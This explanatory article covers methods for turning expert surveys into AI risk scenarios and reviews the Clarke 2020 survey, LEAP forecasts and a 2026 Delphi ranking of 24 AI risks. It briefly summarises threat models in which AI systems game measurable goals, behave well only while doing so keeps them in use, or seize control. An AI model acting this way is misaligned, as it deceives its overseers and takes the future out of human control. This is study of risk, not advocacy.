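# Building AI risk scenarios from expert surveys

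## From survey answers to scenarios

An AI risk scenario describes one way in which the development and use of artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm. Researchers often begin by surveying people who build AI systems, study them or work on policy for them. They then turn the answers into a handful of contrasting futures that a government or a company can use in planning. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, trace scenario building to military planning in the 1950s. General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell adopted it at the end of the 1960s, and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* brought it to a wide public in 1972.

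Analysts of AI risk turn to experts because there is no historical record of the outcomes that worry them most. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They noted that no AI catastrophe, on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, had ever happened, although some data existed on the sources of such risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also listed the lack of historical data as a cause of uncertainty about AI, alongside the opacity of the systems and the limited access of outside researchers. Expert judgement is an imperfect substitute for such data. Koessler and Schuett warn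 that expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, so survey answers are best read as a record of what informed people believe.

### Scenarios, forecasts and pathways

A scenario describes one possible future in which several developments occur together. It is built from uncertain features of the coming years, called dimensions, such as how fast AI capability grows, whether the leading states race each other or cooperate, and how strong the rules on developers are. The values a dimension can take are its conditions. In this example, they are fast or slow growth, an arms race or cooperation, and weak or strong governance. A configuration combines one condition from every dimension, such as fast growth, an arms race and weak governance. It becomes a scenario once somebody explains how its conditions fit together and what follows from them.

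A forecast is a claim about what will happen or probably will. "AI capability will probably grow fast until 2035" is a forecast. The scenario of fast growth, arms race and weak governance is not a claim of this kind, and its authors may think it improbable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, treats a projection as a forecast when its authors label it "most likely", and a scenario as one image of the future among several (*Definitions and Role of Scenarios*). However, the IPCC (2007) noted that some studies call their best-guess forecasts scenarios, and the distinction becomes even less clear when analysts attach probabilities to a whole set of scenarios.

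An expert's probability for one outcome is an upper limit on the probability of any scenario that includes it. If the expert gives fast growth a 60 per cent chance, a scenario that combines fast growth with an arms race and weak governance can have a chance of at most 60 per cent. Each detail a writer adds lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged.

A pathway is a scenario told as an ordered chain of causes, from present conditions to an outcome. In the example, it might run as follows. Capability grows fast, and two governments, each afraid of falling behind, press their companies to release systems early. Regulators have no power to stop a release. One company deploys a system with faults it had no time to find, and the faults cause widespread harm. A list of risks, by contrast, might contain cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI systems as separate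 entries, without showing whether one leads to another or whether an arms race makes all of them worse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed many such classifications and found few step-by-step accounts of how present systems could come to threaten humanity.

Kosow and Gaßner define a scenario as including the path to a future state, but *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) also counts descriptions of an end state alone. It compares these to photographs, and scenarios that trace a development to films. A regulator can use a description of 2035 to see what to prepare for, and if the scenario includes the path, she can also see at which step she might intervene.

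### Five decisions

Turning survey answers into scenarios requires five decisions: which dimensions to include, which conditions each dimension can take, which conditions go together, how many scenarios to keep, and who writes the story. Either the analysts or the experts can make each decision.

Analysts choose the dimensions first, because respondents can't rate what the questionnaire leaves out. They can take them from the literature or collect them from participants in workshops and survey rounds. Kosow and Gaßner describe a way to shorten a list that grows too long. Each factor is scored on how strongly it directly influences every other factor, from 0 for no influence to 3 for strong influence, and the scores are entered in a square table. A factor's row total measures its influence on the others, and its column total measures their influence on it. Analysts then keep the factors with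 high row totals, usually 10 to 20 of them. Suppose capability growth scored 3 for its effect on the arms race and 2 for its effect on governance, for a row total of 5, while governance scored 1 for each of its two effects, for a total of 2. Governance would be the first candidate for removal, and readers of the finished scenarios might never learn that analysts had considered it.

The choice of conditions matters because no later calculation can restore one that the questionnaire left out. Kosow and Gaßner concede that this choice stays subjective however mathematical the rest of the procedure is. In their example, analysts allow an oil price of 100 or 150 dollars and must decide whether to allow 200 as well. In the AI example, a panel that can tick only "fast" or "slow" cannot report that growth might stop, and one that must choose between "arms race" and "cooperation" cannot describe cooperation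 within two blocs that race against each other. Chin chose both dimensions and conditions without a panel, adapting seven dimensions of risk from the literature, including intent and reach, and giving each two or three possible values.

As dimensions are added, the number of possible configurations quickly becomes unmanageable. Three dimensions with two conditions each yield 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations, which a person can read through in a minute. Twenty such dimensions yield 1,048,576. One remedy is to drop most dimensions. Koessler and Schuett describe the common matrix that crosses the two most important driving forces to produce exactly four scenarios. If those are growth and the arms race, governance is left out of the matrix and appears in the scenarios only if the writer adds it. Other methods keep more dimensions and reduce the number of configurations. In morphological analysis,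 for example, an analyst or a panel removes every configuration that contains incompatible conditions. The choice between an analyst and a panel strongly affects whose view of the future the remaining configurations reflect.

The number of scenarios to keep depends largely on how many readers can take in. Kosow and Gaßner put the maximum at four or five, because people cannot usefully distinguish more than that. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, a 2019 paper on routes to human-level AI, Gruetzemacher and Paradice give a range of two to eight for traditional methods and 30 to 50 for scenario network mapping, a workshop method that links many small scenarios in a graph. Recipients sometimes request another scenario. Van Notten and colleagues report that a Dutch housing minister, after receiving three scenarios for the Netherlands in 2030, asked for a fourth that incorporated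 her government's current strategy.

Someone then has to turn the chosen configuration into a sequence of events. Given fast growth, an arms race and weak governance, one author may write that the race led governments to waive their rules, and another that the absence of rules let the race begin. These two pathways have different points of intervention, and if the experts never gave an order of events, the author has to supply one. Kosow and Gaßner discuss a project on Europe's energy future in which analysts fed the results of an expert survey into workshops and drew up three scenarios for 2030. They caution that scenarios do not fully preserve the quality of survey results, since the writers must select what to include. They also recommend that separate teams work out the components for each topic, so that no team steers the result towards a combination it already has in mind.

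"Predefined" and "expert-generated" describe who makes these decisions. In a fully predefined exercise, the analysts make all five and the experts only judge the finished scenarios. In a fully expert-generated exercise, the experts supply everything, including the narrative. Most projects lie in between. Van Notten and colleagues likewise treat participation and desk research as two poles with many hybrids. For example, a project may take its dimensions from analysts, its ratings from experts and its combinations from a computer. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "based on expert opinion" which decisions the experts made.

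Giving experts more of the decisions also has a drawback, because they may favour their own research. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists in human-level AI were supposed to agree on a path from the AI of that time to the human level. The participants tended to advocate roadmaps that suited their own research, and the organisers ended up with a loose map of seven milestone scenarios instead of a common path.

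### Separate ratings and joint judgements

An expert can rate a condition by itself ("How likely is an arms race?") or judge it jointly with others ("How likely is an arms race if capability grows fast?" or "Can an arms race coexist with strong governance?"). Some methods use both. In cross-impact analysis, as Koessler and Schuett describe it, experts first estimate the probability of each event independently, then its probability given each of the other events.

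Joint judgements provide information that separate ratings cannot. If an expert gives fast growth and an arms race a 60 per cent chance each, the chance of both could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if they overlap as little as possible, to 60 per cent, if they always occur together. An analyst who multiplies the two figures gets 36 per cent, but only by assuming that growth and racing are independent. Asking the expert how likely an arms race is under fast growth removes the need for that assumption. If the answer is 80 per cent, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent.

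A second difficulty is that when several experts are surveyed, an analyst who builds a scenario from the majority view on each dimension can end up with one that no expert expects. Suppose one expert expects fast growth, an arms race and strong governance; a second expects fast growth, cooperation and weak governance; and a third expects slow growth, an arms race and weak governance. The majority view on each dimension gives fast growth, an arms race and weak governance, a combination that none of the three described.

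Analysts often ask experts to rate each condition separately, without rating pairs, because this requires far fewer judgements. With twenty dimensions of two conditions each, every expert gives 40 separate ratings, whereas rating every pair of conditions from different dimensions would take 760. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

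A Delphi survey can show which conditions experts think belong together only if some questions cover more than one condition. It is an anonymous survey in several rounds, usually two to four, in which experts see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. In the classical form, as Kosow and Gaßner describe it, experts whose answers differ notably from the panel's main tendency must give reasons. If every question concerns a single condition, the experts only produce better-considered separate ratings. Koessler and Schuett report that the technique is usually more accurate than a plain average of individual judgements for near-term forecasts and known quantities. They found only one study of long-term accuracy, in which a panel correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession would come about over 30 years, and this is weak support for using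 Delphi surveys to study AI catastrophes.

### Grouping people or grouping conditions

Many projects reduce many survey answers to a few scenarios using cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods that group items with similar numbers. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups in advance, and each group's average, called its cluster centre, represents the group. The result depends heavily on what the analyst treats as an item. The table below uses invented data to show how likely four experts consider each of the six conditions, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

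| Expert | Fast growth | Slow growth | Arms race | Cooperation | Weak governance | Strong governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To group respondents, an analyst compares the rows. A and B differ by 2 points in total, while A and C differ by 22, so the respondents fall into two camps. One expects fast growth, an arms race and weak governance, and the other expects the opposite on every dimension. Each camp's average is close to its members' answers, and an analyst can develop it into a scenario that those members would probably recognise.

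To group conditions, the analyst compares columns instead. If the analyst uses only the averages, all six conditions look identical because each averages 3, and fast growth lands in the same group as slow growth. Yet none of the four experts rated any condition a 3. Comparing the full columns, expert by expert, gives a better result. Fast growth and weak governance match exactly, the arms race comes close, and the three form one group. However, the match shows only that the same experts consider these conditions likely. Expert A may expect fast growth because of cheaper computing and an arms race because of a territorial dispute, and nobody has yet asked A whether fast growth would lead to an arms race.

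## Experts assign probabilities to ready-made scenarios

Researchers can obtain joint judgements by showing experts complete scenarios and asking how likely each one is. An expert who gives a 15 per cent chance to "fast growth, an arms race and weak governance" has judged all three conditions together. However, she can't change the scenarios on the list.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) used this method in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to study how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so the figures show what one community believed at that time. Members of this community were on average more concerned than the wider groups of AI experts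 in earlier surveys, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the survey.

### Five scenarios and an "other" option

Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios and of a sixth option, "other scenarios". They chose each probability from a list of values because the survey team thought people reason poorly about very small probabilities. The team asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

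In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two more scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Part 1, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a police robot, trained to lower the crime rate, that makes it as hard as possible to report a crime. In Part 2, training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behaviour keeps them in use, then fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence.

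The remaining two scenarios depend on human intentions. In "War", developments in AI worsen a war between humans until it becomes an existential catastrophe. In "Misuse", one or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe.

All the answers are conditional on a catastrophe, so an expert's answer for a scenario has to be multiplied by their estimate of the total risk to get the scenario's overall probability. Astral Codex Ten reports from the unpublished full paper that the median respondent put the total risk at about 10 per cent, while individual estimates ran from 0.1 to 100 per cent. An expert who puts the total at 10 per cent and gives war 10 per cent therefore sees a 1 per cent chance of an AI-driven war destroying humanity's future. With the same answer for war, the most optimistic respondent would see a 0.01 per cent chance and the most pessimistic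 a 10 per cent chance.

The event respondents had to suppose was also very broad. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would thus count if a safe and advanced AI system could have prevented it but nobody had built one. One reader objected that this definition lumps together the dangers of too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses. The survey team had meant to include such cases but conceded that the instructions should have made this clear. Some respondents may therefore have imagined a much wider set of catastrophes than others.

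### Similar averages, dissimilar experts

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other" it was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other". Judging by these figures, the experts may have considered all five named scenarios about equally likely.

Few respondents divided their probability evenly among the six options, which would have given each about 17 per cent. Instead, 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Clarke and colleagues found that answers lay an average of 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. For comparison, they calculated the average distance under complete polarisation,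 with six equal camps each putting 100 per cent on a different option. It would be about 28 points, because five sixths of the answers would lie 16.7 points from the mean and one sixth would lie 83.3 points from it. The actual distances were about one third to two thirds of that. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Adding up medians can also mislead. Superintelligence and the two parts of *What failure looks like* all describe AI systems taking control of the future. Their three medians add up to between 30 and 37.5 per cent, which suggests that AI takeover made up about a third of the risk. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's three probabilities and took the median of those totals, it was 50 per cent. In an extreme case, if three experts each give 50 per cent to a different takeover scenario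 and nothing to the other two, every scenario has a median of zero, although all three experts give takeover a total of 50 per cent.

When a reader asked whether the disagreement came from a few schools of thought, each favouring its own combination of scenarios, the survey team calculated the correlations between the scenarios. They found only weak ones, but noted that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger links. People who worked on policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave somewhat more to failures of AI systems, but Astral Codex Ten estimates the gap at only roughly 10 versus 15 per cent.

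Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have done so without finding its premises less plausible. The probabilities are shares of a fixed total, so an old scenario's share can shrink because people have thought of new ones, and most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the preceding four years or so.

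### Overlapping scenarios and the size of "other"

Probabilities add up to 100 per cent only if every possible catastrophe fits exactly one option. Clarke and colleagues tried to ensure this with exclusions. Part 1 excluded cases in which Superintelligence or Part 2 also occurred, and Misuse excluded misuse in wars that would not have happened without AI. Some overlap remained. Suppose two countries go to war over a border, as they would have without AI, and one uses AI-designed weapons that turn the war into an existential catastrophe. This fits "War", because AI made a human war worse, and also "Misuse", because the exclusion covers only wars that AI brought about.

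An expert who gives this future a 20 per cent chance can enter it in several ways. She can count the full 20 under both misuse and war, which brings her total to 120 per cent if her answers add up to 100 with it counted once. She can also split it evenly between the two, or put all of it under war. Three experts with the same beliefs could therefore report 20, 10 and 0 per cent for misuse, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that they disagree.

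The published means add up to at least 105 per cent: 16, 16 and 18 for the three takeover scenarios, at least 15 each for war and misuse, and 25 for "other". Rounding can't explain all of the excess. Overlap between scenarios may have contributed, and so may the one-hour rule, because it meant that each mean could come from a slightly different group of people. The team released only summary statistics, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

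Several respondents noticed that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The team had struggled with the same problem in about ten test sessions of the questionnaire, where one tester would ask for a change and the next would ask to reverse it. The overlap also limits what a funder can do with the results. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* matched each scenario to a field of research and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on aligning AI systems with human goals. One of the survey's authors replied that the figures could not support that conclusion, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could reduce several risks at once.

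"Other" received the largest share of any option, a quarter of the probability, but it has no conditions of its own and may contain dozens of unrelated futures, each less likely than war or misuse. Some respondents described what they had in mind. Most of these descriptions had no public write-up at the time, but at least a few were explicit variations on the three takeover scenarios. The size of the category therefore partly reflects what the list left out and partly how narrowly respondents read the listed scenarios. Together, the takeover scenarios had a mean of 49 per cent. Counting every "other" answer as a variant of one of them would raise this to 74 per cent, and the true share lies somewhere between.

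Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should develop neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* later drew on the survey, among other sources, for its account of catastrophes that result from human decisions. Answers outside the list were left out of the comparison of probabilities, but they could still help later scenario writers.

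### The case for a fixed list

The survey team chose these five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, and they hoped the results would help researchers with different views understand one another. A shared list gives people who disagree common terms for discussing their differences. Fixed questions also let the team report comparable figures for everyone without first interpreting 75 free-text answers.

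The team later doubted this choice. Fixed questions about probability require concepts that everybody understands in the same way, and the field did not yet have them. Two respondents might have different ideas of what belongs to the Superintelligence scenario and so answer different questions without anyone noticing. The team advised others to include more open questions or conduct interviews, and also mentioned Delphi surveys. Open questions take longer to answer, however, and tired respondents may give worse answers to the rest of the survey or drop out. Free-text answers are also harder to compare, and the analyst who later sorts them into categories makes many of the same decisions as someone who writes a list in advance.

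Another option is to keep the list but have experts rate the scenarios instead of assigning probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how convincing they found various "threat models", another name for risk scenarios. Such ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so overlap between scenarios doesn't distort them. But they don't provide probabilities, and an expert may find a scenario convincing as an explanation yet still consider it very unlikely.

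### LEAP: which scenario will the panel choose?

A more recent project applies ready-made scenarios to AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results from LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records who answer new questions every month. One of the first questions described three possible states of AI capability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress.

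According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI in the rapid scenario writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Even in the slow scenario, AI can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can produce a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Household robots can make coffee in some homes, though more slowly than most people.

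The organisers asked panel members what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress", not how likely each scenario was. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28 per cent to choose slow progress, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, at first presented these numbers as the chances of each scenario, but the organisers corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the corrected version.

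Asking experts what share of the panel will choose a scenario is substantially different from asking how likely the scenario is, because experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer to the first question. Suppose one expert sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and thinks everyone on the panel would recognise it. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both can answer "23 per cent". A third expert gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15 per cent if it does not. She should therefore expect a share of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or 21.5 per cent, which is more than twice her own probability of rapid progress. At least one panel member has said he misread the question and gave his own probability, so the published average probably mixes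 answers to the two questions.

The organisers chose the unusual wording because there will be no objective test in 2030 of which scenario came true, but they will be able to count the panel's votes and score every forecast against those votes. They also argued that an expert who would call any future "rapid" can still provide useful information about how others will judge it. Critics suggested asking for both the expert's own probability of each scenario and a forecast of the vote, which would have kept the two separate but made the questionnaire longer.

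LEAP's question has no "other" option, so a panellist who expects AI to stagnate until 2030 has to choose the slow scenario, the closest of the three, even if she rejects most of its description. Because each panellist chooses only the closest scenario, the answers don't overlap and every future is covered. However, a vote for "slow progress" may stand for anything from no progress to robots that make coffee. Some respondents thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario when they answered. Each scenario also combines many capabilities, and the instructions acknowledged that some might advance faster than others. Panellists had to choose the best overall match, so it is impossible to tell from their votes whether they expected brilliant software alongside clumsy robots, as it would be if they had rated each capability separately.

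The organisers defended the short list as a compromise between completeness and the effort required of respondents. More scenarios would cover more futures, but describing these three already took about three pages. The organisers regard the question as one of many in a larger set, and some of the others have a clearer meaning.

In the spring of 2026, for example, the panel did divide probability among ready-made options. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question about the impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts assigned 35 per cent to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9, 11 per cent to level 10 and the remaining 30 per cent to lower levels. Because the levels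 are ranked, overlap is less of a problem than with scenarios such as war and misuse.

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the organisers could see how individuals' forecasts had changed. The mean expected level among experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The overall increases were small, but 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one.

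The same survey's question about AGI was worded more clearly than its question about the three scenarios. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 per cent. This is still a forecast of other people's opinions, but it is the probability of a single event, and two experts who give the same figure mean the same thing by it.

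### From scenario to catastrophe

LEAP has also used its progress scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, once assuming slow progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert forecasts.

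| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The risk under rapid progress is five times as high by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But faster progress alone may not explain the gap. An expert who expects rapid progress to come with an arms race will include the danger of the race in her answer, and she has no way to report the two effects separately.

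Clarke and colleagues asked the reverse question in 2020. They assumed a catastrophe and asked which scenario had led to it, whereas LEAP assumes a scenario and asks how likely a catastrophe is. To convert one answer into the other, an analyst also needs the probability of each scenario. For example, a hypothetical expert might give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and put the risk of catastrophe in each at 2, 5 and 10 per cent respectively. Her overall risk estimate would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.1 per cent. Rapid progress contributes 2 percentage points of this, so if a catastrophe occurred, the probability that it followed rapid progress would be 39 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent she initially gave that scenario.

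The published LEAP figures do not allow this calculation for the panel as a whole. The report on catastrophic risk gives no result for moderate progress, and the percentages of 23 and 28 from 2025 are predicted shares of a vote. If someone used them as probabilities anyway, and assumed a risk of between 2 and 10 per cent under moderate progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be between 3.8 and 7.8 per cent. That range would look like the panel's opinion even though no panellist was asked for the probabilities behind it.

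For another question, the organisers did keep each expert's answers together. To find how much of the total risk of a global catastrophe experts attribute to AI, they divided each respondent's figure for AI by the same respondent's figure for all causes, then took the median. The median share was 67 per cent under rapid progress and roughly 30 per cent under slow progress.

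## Experts rate a fixed list of risks under two policies

Experts can judge a single risk more easily than a complete scenario, because they don't have to imagine how the rest of the future fits around it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause by September 2030. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Delphi survey, which had three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if policy stayed as it was.

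### The list and the panel

The analysts took their list from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which classifies risks described in earlier frameworks. The repository now covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The survey used the 24 subdomains as its list of risks, which range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and the interaction of many AI systems.

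Some entries on the list overlap, although the survey team wanted them to be clearly distinct and together cover the whole field. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon fits both.

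The team invited 826 people, drawn from its own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others joined through a public sign-up form and targeted outreach, and there is no response rate for these groups. Participants needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. About 45 per cent worked at universities and 4 per cent at leading AI companies, and 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. The team warns that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

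Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The ranking therefore compares ratings from partly different groups, each of which may worry most about its own subject. Participants all considered the full list of 24 risks in only one question, where they picked the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

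### One hundred points over five levels

For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who thought substantial harm most likely but feared a catastrophe might put 60 points on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic.

The questionnaire defined each level of severity for ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. For example, substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of 1 to 100 million dollars. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Meeting any one of these criteria was enough, so two experts could give the same probability while one was thinking of a pandemic and the other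 of financial fraud.

The financial threshold is low compared with a million deaths, and some experts considered it easy to reach. In several comments, experts treated 20 billion dollars a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading the 100 billion dollar threshold over five years, and one concluded that AI-assisted scams had already passed that level. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each lost a year of work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole prospered. The results are therefore hard to compare with LEAP's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

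Experts distributed their points twice, once for each of two policies. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as before, with no additional AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The two policies, which the study calls scenarios, differ only in the response to AI risk. They don't specify how fast AI capability grows or whether states race or cooperate, so each expert had to make their own assumptions about the rest of the future.

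The team kept the second description short because it feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. It accepted that experts might then imagine different measures. In the comments, one expert counted compulsory testing before release among the pragmatic mitigations, and another assumed that the mitigations would do nothing about competition between companies. The difference between an expert's two answers therefore depends partly on which measures the expert imagined.

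### Three rounds of feedback

In the second round, participants saw histograms of the panel's answers together with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. The third round repeated this with the new results. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

Feedback can narrow the spread of answers because people learn something or because they move towards the group. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5, 10 and 45 per cent, for an average of 20. If each moves halfway to the average, the answers become 12.5, 15 and 32.5. The range shrinks from 40 points to 20 and the average stays the same, although nobody has learned anything except what the others think. If instead the third expert learns from a comment that she misread the definition of a catastrophe, and lowers her answer to 15, the range shrinks to 10 points and the average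 falls to 10 per cent. An analyst needs the experts' reasons as well as their numbers to tell these cases apart.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds or whether their spread narrowed. Some comments describe individual changes. One expert revised the ratings for competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, after considering how many severe harms could be traced back to it. Others stood by their earlier estimates, and one argued at length against a point in the summary of the panel's comments. To measure the effect of feedback, an analyst would have to follow the same people through all three rounds, because the departure of the 58 who did not complete them could itself change the spread. The survey also pre-filled people's previous answers, which made it easier to keep a rating than to change it.

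At the end, experts still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical data, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### From individual answers to a ranking

The team pooled the answers by averaging the points experts gave to each level. It also calculated each risk's mean severity, counting negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual were as follows.

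| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 risks still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some of the largest reductions were for risks that started high. Experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, or the ratings may have had more room to fall, but the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

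The order within the top five is uncertain because the scores are so close. It also depends on the measure. If the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information would fall below AI systems that pursue their own goals, for which that chance was about 17 per cent. Two risks can have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe. The expert who put 60 points on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic has a mean of 3.55, and so does one who puts 45 on substantial, 55 on severe and none on catastrophic.

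The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is an average of individual probabilities, so the experts could have broadly agreed or split into two opposed camps. MIT FutureTech's *Severity & Concern*, a web page with interactive charts of the results, describes such figures as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Experts did not have to choose a single level, but this wording could lead a reader to think that about a fifth of them predicted a catastrophe.

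### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The 24 risks can occur together, unlike the options in a survey where exactly one scenario has to be true, so adding their probabilities does not give the chance that at least one occurs. Eighteen of them have at least a 10 per cent chance each, which adds up to at least 180 per cent. The five in the table add up to 89.9 per cent. For a forecaster who held exactly those five figures, the chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 63 per cent if they were independent. It could be as low as 21.5 per cent if the other four only ever happened alongside the most likely one, or as high as 89.9 per cent if no two ever happened together. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

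Some of the risks also cause others. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between companies doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could lead one of them to release a system that helps terrorists make a weapon. An expert could then count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons, or all three.

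The comments suggest that experts handled such cases differently. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, including races and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating, reasoning that its consequences belonged under other risks. Part of the gap between their ratings may therefore reflect where each expert counted later harm rather than a disagreement about the risks themselves.

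Comments like these describe parts of a pathway, but the experts offered them unprompted and sometimes disagreed about the order of events. The first expert saw governance failure as a cause of racing, while another said that racing leads developers to lobby for weaker regulation. Both may be right, because the two can reinforce each other. The questionnaire had no question about which influence was stronger or came first, so the ranking doesn't show an order of events.

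### Questions that would supply the links

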